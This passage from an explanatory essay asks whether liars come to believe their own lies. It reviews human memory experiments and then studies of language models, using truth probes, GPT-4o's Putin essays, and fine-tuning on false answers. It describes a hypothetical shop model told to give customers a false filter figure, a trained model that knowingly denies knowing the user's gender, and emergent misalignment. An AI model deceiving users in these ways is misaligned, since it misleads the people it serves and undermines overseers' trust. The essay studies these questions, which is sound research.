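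In 2001 Zaragoza and colleagues varied the interviewer's reaction to these guesses. The interviewer told some people that their answer was correct and gave others a neutral "OK". A week later, those who had been told they were right were more likely to remember seeing the invented detail, and more confident about it. The difference remained one to two months later. A customer who nods at the 90% figure may have a similar effect on the saleswoman.

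Chrobak and Zaragoza found in 2008 that people can also falsely remember whole events they invented. Participants watched a film in which a camp counsellor stood up to make an announcement, lost her balance and fell. Two days later, an interviewer falsely told them that a prank had caused the fall and made them explain what the prank was, who was behind it and how it worked. Before the final memory tests, the researchers warned some participants that the interview had included questions about things that never happened. After one week, those who had been warned showed no clear sign of believing their stories. After eight weeks, the warning no longer prevented false memories, and participants reported their inventions as part of the film nearly half the time. Some of the participants who did this had rejected the same story at one week.

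The warning gave anyone who was knowingly sticking to a false story a good reason to drop it, so these errors are probably real memory errors. Chrobak and Zaragoza later suggested that people come to remember an invented event as real when it explains something they saw, as the prank explained the fall. By this reasoning, the saleswoman is more likely to remember an invented reason for the laboratory's low result as true than she is a bare figure of 90%.

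*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 people. On average, forced guessing increased false memories by 0.61 standard deviations, but the results varied so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.84 to 2.05. The average was 1.12 when researchers compared details that people had invented with false details that the same people had never heard of. It was 0.32 when they compared different groups of people, and chance could explain that result. The 0.32 probably underestimates the effect of inventing details, because in half of the 18 comparisons behind it, the other group had also made up answers, but voluntarily.

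The first figure is probably too high, because asking people about a theft suggests that one happened. Suppose people later "remember" 10% of false details they have never heard of, 25% of those an interviewer asked about without making them answer, and 35% of those they had to invent. Inventing seems to add 25 percentage points, but the question alone accounts for 15. Riesthuis and colleagues found signs of this effect of questioning in two studies, where people who did not have to guess still reported more false details in response to questions they had heard before than to new ones.

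People who guessed voluntarily, when they could have said "I don't know", were more likely to repeat their guesses later than people who had to guess. But those who chose to answer may already have thought they had seen the detail, and the researchers left out those who chose not to answer, so the result may not mean that a freely chosen lie lasts better in memory than a forced one.

None of these people were lying. The interviewer had told them to guess, and the film contained no true answer for them to hide. But the saleswoman has read the true figure, so her memory of it competes with the lie.

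### Inventing a robber

Pickel (2004), in *The effects of self-generated misinformation on eyewitness memory*, tested a situation closer to the saleswoman's. People watched a videotaped robbery. In an interview afterward, some described the robber truthfully, some made up a description of him, and some made up details about another person. A fourth group had no interview. A week later, everyone tried to remember what the robber really looked like.

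People who had invented a robber and people who had not been interviewed both remembered fewer correct details than truthful witnesses did. Those who had lied about someone else did better. Lying in general therefore doesn't seem to damage memory. More likely, people who describe a false robber miss a chance to practise remembering the real one.

The people who invented a robber also reported more wrong details than either the truthful witnesses or those without an interview, which missed practice does not explain. Some of these details came from their own inventions, which Pickel suggests they may have come to believe. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (2023), a review of research on lying and suggestion, describes the same combination of omitted true details and added false ones in people who made up an alibi.

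In Pickel's second experiment, witnesses who answered with false information she had prepared for them did as badly as those who made up their own. *Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory if suggestions are other-generated* describes a study in which people watched a five-minute crime video and answered questions about it twice, a week apart. An investigator's suggestions affected their memory more than their own guesses did. A seller who reads the 90% figure from a script may therefore be no safer than one who invents it.

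Inventing something can also help people remember that they invented it. Lane and Zaragoza found that when people generated their own descriptions of falsely suggested objects, they were more likely to remember seeing the objects, but they also remembered more accurately where the objects had come from. The extra thought seems to make the false item more vivid and its origin more memorable. Which effect matters more may depend on the person and on how much time has passed.

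### Denying, pretending to forget and inventing

In *When lying changes memory for the truth*, Otgaar and Baker (2018) proposed that different lies damage memory differently because they require different amounts of mental effort. A denial can be a single word, which leaves little to remember. Someone who pretends to have forgotten an event avoids going over it, and so may really forget parts of it. Inventing a story takes the most effort and leaves a detailed memory that is easy to mistake for a memory of a real event.

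Experiments support the first part of this account fairly well. Vieira and Lane (2013) had people study simple objects and then lie or tell the truth about objects they had and had not seen. Participants later had more trouble remembering their false denials than their false descriptions. The study had only 24 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Lying*.

Otgaar and colleagues (2014) showed children and adults a video and had some of them falsely deny seeing certain details. A week later, these people tended to forget discussing those details with the interviewer. The researchers named this denial-induced forgetting, and Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016) found it again with pictures, which are harder to remember than videos. People mainly forget the conversation rather than the thing they denied. For example, a man who falsely tells the police he never saw a gun may later admit that he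 saw it but sincerely insist that they never asked him about it.

Denying an event can sometimes damage memory of it too. In *The Effects of Repeated Denials and Fabrication on Memory* (Battista, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2020), people recalled details less well if they had denied them four times than if they had denied them once. Romeo, Otgaar and colleagues also found some memory loss after people denied details of an upsetting scene (*The impact of lying about a traumatic virtual reality experience on memory*, 2018). In *The Effects of Complex False Denials on Memory*, Battista, Curci and colleagues had 159 people watch a theft and then deny either everything about it or only some details. Denying only some details is harder because the liar has to keep track of what to admit. These more demanding denials also affected memory of the theft, as Otgaar and Baker would expect.

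Studies of feigned forgetting show most clearly that lying weakens memory because liars don't practice recalling the truth. In 1999 Christianson and Bylin had people read about a crime and imagine that they had committed it. Some then pretended to have forgotten it, while others reported it truthfully. A week later, when everyone had to be honest, the pretenders remembered fewer details than the others. Later researchers added a group who were not questioned until the final test, and this group remembered about as little as the pretenders.

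Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *False Denials and False Memory Formation*, tested another possibility, that denying something actively inhibits the memory of it. People studied lists of related words, such as "tears", "sorrow" and "grief", which often lead them to falsely remember a related word that wasn't listed, such as "cry". In one experiment, those who then denied having seen the words made fewer of these errors. This is consistent with inhibition, because weakened memories of the listed words would be less likely to bring "cry" to mind. Less practice at recalling the listed words could have the same result.

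There is less support for the claim that effort causes all these differences. If it did, the effects of inventing a story should depend on a person's mental capacity. In *The role of executive functions in the effects of lying on memory*, Battista, Otgaar and colleagues looked for such differences among 147 people who made up a story about a robbery video, denied what it showed or told the truth, and then answered honestly two days later. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* summarises several recent experiments on invented stories and concludes that neither mental capacity nor an incentive to lie seems to change how often such stories produce false memories. Otgaar and Baker may therefore have correctly described the effects of each kind of lie but not their cause.

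### Lying about one's own childhood

Danielle Polage's studies come closest to measuring belief in a deliberate lie. In research published in 2004, people rated how likely it was that various events had happened to them before the age of ten. About two weeks later, they told an experimenter that one of the unlikely events had happened, and a week after that they rated the events again, this time honestly. On average, lying made them less likely to think the event had happened. Polage called this fabrication deflation. It may occur because making up an event makes people notice that they have no memory of it.

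Across two studies, however, between 10% and 16% of people came to rate the event as more likely to have happened, which Polage called fabrication inflation. In 2012 she reported that this was more common among people who were worse at source monitoring, as the source-confusion account predicts. It was also more common among people who lied often and felt uncomfortable about it, which fits cognitive dissonance. But ratings can rise by chance, so these percentages are evidence that lying changes belief only if ratings rise less often when people have not lied.

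Polage's 2017 study allowed this comparison. She chose four childhood events that each of 45 students was fairly sure had not happened, usually rated about 2 on a scale from 1 to 8. The students wrote a false story about one event and then told it to an interviewer who was supposedly trying to detect lies. They told an unprepared lie about a second, wrote about a third without telling anyone, and did nothing with the fourth. After two weeks, their ratings had risen by these amounts:

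| | Told to the interviewer | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in writing | 1.51 | 0.80 |
| Not planned | 1.02 | 0.44 |

The students rated even the events they had not lied about as 0.44 points more likely than before. Polage had chosen events with low ratings, which had more room to rise than to fall. Telling a lie added 0.65 points on average, an increase that chance would produce about three times in a hundred. Planning a lie added 0.43 points, which could easily be chance. Polage concluded that telling a lie matters more than planning one, but the two effects differ by only 0.22 points, far too small a difference to detect in a study of 45 people.

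After telling a lie, the students typically rated the event at a little over 3, still on the "did not happen" side of the scale. They had become less sure that the event was false, but they had not come to believe it happened. Polage also accepts that some may have been keeping up the lie or giving the answer they thought she wanted. The study does not explain why average belief rose here but fell in the 2004 study.

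### Remembering without believing

Believing that something happened is different from having a memory of it. People believe they were born but don't remember it, and sometimes they have a vivid memory of something they no longer believe happened. In a 2013 study, Otgaar and colleagues repeatedly suggested to people that they had once ridden in a hot-air balloon. After the researchers revealed that this was untrue, 13% of the adults and 15% of the children still had a memory of the ride but no longer believed it had happened.

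A liar could be in the same position. The saleswoman might picture the figure 90 printed in the report but dismiss the picture because she remembers making the figure up. She would then have a false memory but no false belief. She could also come to believe that the filter removes 75% without any particular memory of the report, much as Polage's students became less sure about their childhoods. In most witness experiments, researchers ask people whether they saw something, and the answers don't always show how sure people are that it happened.

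The evidence on denials is similarly split. Otgaar and colleagues found in 2016 that people who denied details forgot discussing them but did not become less likely to believe they had seen them. Polage found in 2019 that denying childhood events did lower belief in them. People may find it easier to doubt an event from twenty years ago than a picture they saw recently.

### Whether the truth stays in unconscious memory

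Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that a self-deceiver can lose the truth from conscious memory while keeping it in unconscious memory. Retrieval-induced forgetting seems to be one way this could happen, since someone who can't recall a word may still retain some trace of it.

The experiments on lying only partly support the first half of this proposal, because liars usually forget some details and keep the rest. They offer little support for the second half, because the main studies asked people to recall or recognise things, which tests conscious memory. To demonstrate unconscious memory, a study would have to show that a forgotten fact still affects people in other ways. For instance, a seller who can no longer recall the figure 60% might relearn it faster than she would learn a new figure.

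Forgetting alone would not meet Gur and Sackeim's criteria for self-deception, which require that a motive keep the true belief out of awareness. People who pretended to forget a crime later remembered about as much as people who had just not talked about it, so their forgetting can be explained without a motive to hide the truth. A self-deceiver also needs to forget the fact while continuing to tell the lie, but people who deny something tend to remember it and forget that they denied it.

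The timing also fits poorly with an evolutionary explanation. The film viewers took weeks to accept a whole invented event, and a false memory that forms that slowly can't help a liar who faces questions today. False memories of smaller details can form within a week, which might help someone who tells the same lie repeatedly, but these memories could still be a by-product of how memory works.

### The saleswoman's two numbers

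If the saleswoman has confused her sales pitch with the report, she may still answer 75% rather than 90%, because the researcher pays her more the closer she gets to the true figure. Suppose she remembers both 60% and 90% and thinks each is equally likely to have come from the report. If she answers 90%, she has an even chance of being exactly right or 30 points out, so her average error is 15 points. If she answers 75%, she will be 15 points out either way, which is the same average error with less risk.

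She could therefore say 75% without believing that the filter removes 75%. To find out whether she believes it, the researcher could ask how likely she thinks it is that the report said 60%, 75% or 90%. If she has lost track of the source, she should divide her confidence between 60% and 90%. If she thinks the laboratory was too strict, she should be sure that the report said 60%.

Her lie is also unlikely to become a false memory, because a number has no faces or places to make it vivid. The stories she tells around it are more likely to become one. If she tells customers about an invented family whose water tasted clean within a day, she may eventually remember the family as real. If a customer asks whether any test has found a lower figure and she says no, she is more likely to forget being asked than to forget the report.

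The researcher could test the role of missed practice by having some sellers reread the report every week while still telling customers 90%. If sellers' figures drift because they never practise the truth, rereading should keep this group's figures close to 60%.

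## How a language model's own statements could alter what it represents as true

Suppose the shop replaces the saleswoman with a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its instructions contain the laboratory report, which gives the figure as 60%, and an order to tell customers 90%. Whether the false figure can affect the model depends on what happens to the text after the customer reads it.

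### Three routes back to the model

A model's long-term knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training it. When a customer sends a message, the model processes the whole conversation so far, producing temporary internal values called activations. It uses these to calculate a probability for every possible next word, adds one word, and repeats the calculation with that word included. Once the model has written "90%", that figure is part of the input for everything it writes afterwards. The weights stay the same, so the effect ends with the conversation unless the software saves notes for later ones.

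Developers can also train the model on what it has written. They might reward it whenever a customer buys, or fine-tune it on its most successful replies. Training changes the weights, so it can affect every later conversation. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes one such effect.

Finally, the shop might publish its conversations, and another developer might train a new model on them. That model could then learn the 90% figure from the text. Since the model that learns the claim need not be the one that wrote it, this is more like the spread of a rumour than a liar coming to believe her own lie.

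The conversational route is the easiest to study, because researchers can replay a conversation with a single sentence changed.

### Four measures of belief

Researchers can't learn what a model believes by offering it money for accuracy, but they can use a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to score how strongly the model represents a statement as true. To build one, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record its activations, and find the combination of activation values that best separates the true statements from the false ones. They then apply the probe to new statements.

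Another measure is the probability the model gives each answer in a multiple-choice question. If it gives "60%" a probability of 0.7 and "90%" a probability of 0.2, it favours the report's figure, whatever confidence it expresses in words. Researchers can also dispute an answer and see whether the model changes it.

The last measure is whether the model uses the claim in later reasoning. For example, a researcher could ask the shop's model how many filters in a row are needed to remove at least 95% of the contaminant. The answer is four if each filter removes 60% of what reaches it, and two if each removes 90%.

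These measures can give different results because a model's answer depends on its instructions as well as on what it represents as true. The shop's model might give "90%" a high probability because it was told to say so, defend the figure to a sceptical customer, and still calculate that a household needs four filters.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) measured belief separately from readiness to defend an answer by having models rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. When the researchers asked for a plainly false answer to an ethical dilemma instead of a correct one, Qwen3-32B's reported belief fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the models, requests for false answers lowered reported belief more than reported readiness to defend the answer, and requests for persuasive wording could raise that readiness.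 Steadiness under challenge is therefore a poor sign of belief, although the study relied on the models' own ratings and did not test whether they actually defended their answers.

These experiments also come closer than most to asking a model about its own lie. After writing a false answer, the models usually still rated it as unlikely to be true. The ratings stayed low when the researchers showed a model its answer in a new conversation, without the instruction to answer falsely, so the models were not just reacting to that instruction.

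Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared the positions models stated with the positions implied by their choices between software tools. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases and its choice of tool in 41%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 25% of cases and its choice of tool in 40%. Some of these changes may be noise, since models sometimes change their answer when researchers repeat a question. The conversations also contained the other model's arguments, so the results do not show how much a model's own statements contributed.

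### Prompts that may change a belief

Tests of honesty often treat a model's answer in a neutral conversation as its belief, and count a contradictory answer under a different prompt as a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this can be a mistake because the different prompt may have changed the belief. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and gave up the claim only after strong contrary evidence or prompts designed to make it break its instructions.

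Smith and his co-authors doubt that Gemini was just following instructions, because telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When they gave it more theatrical roles, such as a secret agent guarding classified documents, a single request to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the plain statement did change what Gemini represented as true, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

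The argument works best when the prompt is good evidence. There is little reason to doubt an operator's plausible statement about the model's own name. But the shop's model was given both the report and an instruction to contradict it, so there is no comparable reason to think that 90% is correct.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in the activations of Google's Gemma 3. They trained a truth probe on simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as true, which suggests that it was tracking the answer the conversation called for. They therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it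 had to separate true from false in either setting.

They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The second probe still scored general science questions correctly, but its scores for questions on the conversation's topic reversed. The accuracy of Gemma's answers also fell, from 78% to zero on questions about chakras and from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

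Gemma had not written either conversation, but when the researchers had it hold a similar one about consciousness, the scores changed in much the same way. When they replayed an argument between two chatbots about whether the chatbots were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Openly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was representing as true whatever fitted the role it was playing, and that its beliefs had not changed in any deeper sense.

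This resembles Chan and Rowbottom's proposal that a self-deceiver's confidence varies with the situation. But the researchers tested few conversations. They also probed the model's activations only after an answer was already in the text, so they can't tell whether the changed representation caused the changed answers.

### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted the induced-compliance method for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The team included the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji and Eddie Harmon-Jones, who defended dissonance theory after the replication in 39 laboratories. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution.

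After each essay, the researchers told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and asked for its true view of Putin, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. It then rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision on seven-point scales. Compared with its ratings after the statistics essays, its ratings were 2.2 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay and 1.8 lower after a hostile one.

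The second study covered 900 conversations and varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the other half, they demanded a particular essay. The table shows the average ratings, in standard deviations from the average for the whole study.

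| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, about a third wider. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it had a choice, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the result.

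The claim that these effects are far larger than those in human studies rests on a misleading comparison. A standard deviation in a human experiment measures differences between people, while here it measures differences between repeated runs of one model. If those runs differ very little, as they may, even a small shift on a seven-point scale would count as several standard deviations.

### Whether the model only continues a consistent text

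Lehr and colleagues recognised that the first study has a simple explanation, since a program that predicts text will tend to follow praise with more praise. They argued that this could not explain the effect of choice, because the essay is in the conversation whether or not GPT-4o chose to write it. They therefore concluded that GPT-4o had developed something that functions like a human sense of self, though they did not claim that it was conscious or felt dissonance.

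This argument overlooks the offer of a choice, which is also part of the conversation and affects what should come next. Someone who volunteers to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone ordered to. A model trained on human writing could learn this pattern and produce warmer ratings after a voluntary essay without having a self to protect. Bem's outsiders reasoned in much the same way about the students who praised a dull task.

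Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, add that any effect in a language model works through the text in its context, and that trivial changes in wording can greatly change its output. They repeated the first study three times and varied who supplied the essay. The ratings followed the essay's view of Putin whether GPT-4o wrote it or the user pasted it in, so the basic shift does not require GPT-4o to be the author. However, they did not vary choice, so they did not test the more interesting finding. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, responded that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and presented new data to defend that claim.

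People may not usually behave in the way that GPT-4o supposedly mimics, since students in the 39 laboratories changed their attitudes about equally with and without a choice. GPT-4o may instead have reproduced what people have written about choice and attitudes, including in decades of psychology textbooks. But models do not always reproduce the results of famous experiments. The model that Matyas and colleagues used did not show the effect of a small payment until they gave it a theory to follow.

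### When the model sees an answer labelled as its own

An experiment on geography suggests that it can matter whether a model made a statement itself. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had a small version of Gemma 3 choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and answered again. The conversation still showed its first answer in some runs, but in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't hide a first answer from people this way, because people remember what they said.

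Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33% when it was hidden. When Gemma received advice that contradicted that answer, the rates rose to 39% and 85%. Showing Gemma its first answer raised the probability that it repeated it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The bias did not appear when the researchers attributed the answer to another model.

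In a further test with easy questions about even numbers, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's correct first answer with a wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when it saw the correct one, so it was not simply copying what it saw. It was much less likely to keep an obviously false answer in its own turn than a plausible one about latitude.

These results are compatible with those of Cummins and colleagues. The opinions and arguments in an essay about Putin can affect a model regardless of who wrote them, but a single letter, "a" or "b", contains neither, so it can be persuasive only because of whose answer it appears to be.

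Later studies also found that this label matters. In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers showed seven models arguments against their answers. The models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when told that the argument came from their own earlier session, though for two models the difference was less than one point. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral questions, reports that models stick more closely to the same content when it is presented as their own past judgement, but that the effect is much weaker in newer models. Current models may therefore not behave as GPT-4o did.

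A model may also carry an answer over to a different question without being asked to be consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traced this effect to a single direction in each model's activations, which is a particular pattern of internal values. Removing that pattern eliminated the effect in all 22 models tested. This suggests that a distinct internal process makes later answers agree more with earlier ones, so a model can become more consistent without reconsidering the evidence.

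For human essay writers, thinking up reasons seems to be an important part of the effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests whether reasons have a similar effect on models. The researchers planted an answer in the conversation, either alone or with an explanation the same model had generated. When a fairly confident user then disputed an answer the model usually gave anyway, adding the explanation made the model only 3.1 percentage points less likely to switch.

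When unchallenged, the models tended to keep a planted answer, even one they rarely gave when starting afresh. Longer explanations made them keep it more often. This case is closer to a lie than most of these experiments are, because the planted text contradicts the model's usual answer. But a model may not represent an answer as false just because it gives that answer less often.

### Opposing evidence and clearly false claims

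Models do not defend their answers the way people with a motive do. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with those that probability theory requires. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

It should therefore keep its answer. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. A reaction of that size here would cut its confidence to about 37% and make it switch. It gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. Even when its first answer was visible, and after the researchers adjusted for the boost this gave, it reacted to disagreement about twice as strongly as it should have. Motivated reasoners, by contrast, give unwelcome evidence too little weight.

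Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested how far opposing evidence moves models on 12 health claims. Four models rated each claim on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own position, and the researchers presented this statement as a finding. They varied the supposed source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. They scored both from 1 to 4 and measured persuasion as

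movement towards the opposing claim / (authority × evidence).

Qi and Lerman report that this measure was near zero for clearly false claims in all four models. However, dividing by as much as 16 makes large movements look small. A model that moved one point in each of the 16 combinations of source and evidence would average only 0.27. Llama's average of 0.26 is consistent with moving about one point each time, which is modest but not negligible. Qwen's average of 0.02 does show that it hardly moved. The models moved more on claims that exaggerated a real effect or used words such as "always" than on clearly false ones.

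Qi and Lerman also compared two models' stated confidence with their internal certainty. If a model states 95% confidence but splits its probability evenly between two of the seven ratings, its internal certainty is only 64% on their measure. Qwen tended to move more under persuasion when the gap between stated confidence and internal certainty was larger. In Llama, larger movements tended to accompany bigger changes in internal certainty. Both relationships were weak, accounting for less than 4% of the variation.

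Qi and Lerman use "cognitive dissonance" to mean only a conflict between new evidence and an earlier answer. They measured changes in ratings and probabilities, not the unpleasant tension that Festinger's theory describes.

### Parallels with human liars and differences

None of the experiments convincingly shows a counterpart in language models to the tension that dissonance theory describes. A researcher could try to adapt Zanna and Cooper's pill study by telling a model that the wording of a request makes models uneasy, and checking whether its ratings shift less. But a smaller shift might again be a response to the words the model was given. Bem's theory fits better because it requires only that people infer their attitudes from what they said and the circumstances in which they said it. But a theory about interpreting one's own behaviour does not explain why GPT-4o's ratings also shifted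 when the user supplied the essay.

Theories of human memory also apply only partly to language models. The saleswoman may forget the 60% because she keeps repeating 90%, but the shop's model receives the report word for word each time it writes, so lack of practice can't remove the 60%. The model starts each new conversation with the same weights, so nothing it told earlier customers remains unless someone has saved it.

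The model could also lose access to the truth when software shortens a long conversation by deleting or summarising its early parts. If the summary keeps "the filter removes 90%" but drops the report and the order to exaggerate, nothing left in the conversation will show that the model's claim was false. The model will then be in the same position as Ike, the prankster fooled by his own diary.

Language models have a partial counterpart to source monitoring, since markers in the text label which parts the model supposedly wrote. But researchers can attach these labels to any text. Gemma's representations changed after conversations it had never held, whereas a person would usually know that someone else's words were not her own.

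The evolutionary theory and motivated reasoning both apply only when someone gains from holding a belief. A model in a single conversation earns no commission, and its weights do not change if a customer believes it. Training that rewards persuasive answers could give a model something like a stake, but any resulting change in what it represents as true would come from training rather than from its own statements in the conversation.

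The question about filters in a row could test the conversational route. The shop's model would tell fifty customers in one long conversation that the filter removes 90% of the contaminant. The researcher would then cancel the order to exaggerate and ask how many filters would remove 95%. He would repeat this with the same fifty answers credited to another seller, and again with no sales talk. If the model answered four every time, it would still be relying on the report. If it answered two only when the false answers were labelled as its own, those answers would have affected its reasoning as well as what it told customers.

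## What happens inside a model trained to assert falsehoods

Suppose the shop removes the laboratory report and the order to exaggerate from its model's instructions, and instead fine-tunes the model on thousands of old replies that give the figure as 90%. Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the words of an example reply more probable. The procedure scores weights only by the probability they give those words, so if one set of weights represents the 90% figure as true and another represents it as false, but both give "90%" the same probability, they score equally.

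*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes three states that a model could be in if it says 90% after this training. It might still represent the claim as false, in which case it is lying. It might have come to represent the claim as true. Or it might have learned to produce "90%" as a reflex whenever someone asks about the filter, without representing the claim as true or false. Researchers often train models to say false things to test lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted what they said.

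Cooney and colleagues then trained their own models and checked what they believed by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. One model learned to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate a sentence into French, it used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. When a user asked about gender directly, its reasoning stated that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, and it then answered that it had no information. The model was lying knowingly rather than deceiving itself, because the belief appeared openly in its reasoning. But it had been trained on examples of exactly this behaviour, so a model that merely learns a false sales pitch may not end up in the same state.

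### Playing Darwin and giving bad medical advice

Whether training on falsehoods changes what a model represents as true seems to depend on the kind of training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared three kinds on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For role-play, they fine-tuned the model on 300 questions and answers in the voice of a character such as Charles Darwin. For character training, which was more thorough, they wrote a description of the character's worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained it on descriptions of itself written in character. They used both procedures for 15 characters from the past.

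The third kind of training used examples of bad medical advice. Jan Betley and colleagues had reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. After training on the bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0%.

Sturgeon and his co-authors then applied a truth probe to each model's activations. They set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. For the characters, they tested false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". They also made the model assert each claim and then challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

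| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Role-play changed what the model said but hardly changed the probe scores. When challenged, the model usually withdrew the claim, often while still speaking as its character, such as Darwin. It defended statements that were both true and accepted in the character's era 65% of the time, so it did not give way to every challenge. Among the outcomes that people call believing one's own lie, this is closest to repeating a claim without believing it.

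The three probe scores are not strictly comparable. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the score of 0.124 comes from layer 30, while the 0.28 comes from layer 56. When Sturgeon and colleagues checked the original model, a probe at layer 30 could not distinguish true statements from false ones in chat format. At layer 56, character training raised the probe scores for the characters' false beliefs by 0.201 relative to similar falsehoods the characters would have rejected. The effect of character training may therefore be closer to that of emergent misalignment than it appears in the table.

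The emergent misalignment result also provides little evidence about whether a model believes its own claims. The training examples were about medicine, but the statements whose scores rose by 0.28 denied historical atrocities or praised people who had committed them. It is as if a month of overselling filters had made the saleswoman more sympathetic to fraud in general, but no one had checked what she now thought of the filter. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's view of the world. More training does not explain the difference, because emergent misalignment still produced larger changes when they trained a character model on the same number of examples.

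A model's defence of a claim is not a reliable sign that it represents the claim as true. Character training produced the highest rate of defence, but raised probe scores less than emergent misalignment did. The 56% in the table also covers false statements on 13 subjects, and probe scores barely moved on some of these. The two measures are only weakly related. Among the role-playing models, the rate of defence was about 7% for statements with below-average probe scores and 27% for those with above-average scores.

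A model that asserts and defends a claim while its activations still mark the claim as false only partly fits the dual-representation view. Sturgeon and colleagues do not make this comparison. A low probe score does not show that the model is unaware of the truth or has a motive to be unaware of it, so the model could be compared at least as well to an actor or an ordinary liar.

### Training on worse and worse answers

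If a model still represents the truth while learning to say something else, this may affect more than its answers on that subject. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. A separate model graded the answers for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five buckets.

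When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a smaller model gave answers that included "Madrid" in the mildest bucket, "London" in the middle one, and a tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico in the worst. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each bucket, then asked each copy open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors to over 60% after training on the worst. Errors in the other subjects produced the same pattern. The models lost little of their general ability, so they had not simply broken down.

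After this training, different measures of the model's beliefs gave conflicting results. Its answers to new questions on the same subject were about as wrong as those it had learned from. When given six options, one of them correct, it still assigned the correct option a higher probability than wrong answers of the kind it had learned. But a truth probe was worse at distinguishing those wrong answers from true ones, and the more wrong the training data was, the worse the probe did.

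One possible reason is that the measures test different things. Training had taught the model to write wrong answers in its own words, whereas a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer and requires only a letter. People, too, can often recognise a fact they fail to recall. A saleswoman who says 90% at the counter might still pick 60% from a list. Another possibility is that training on absurd answers disturbed the activations the probe relies on, in which case its reading would be poor evidence of the model's beliefs.

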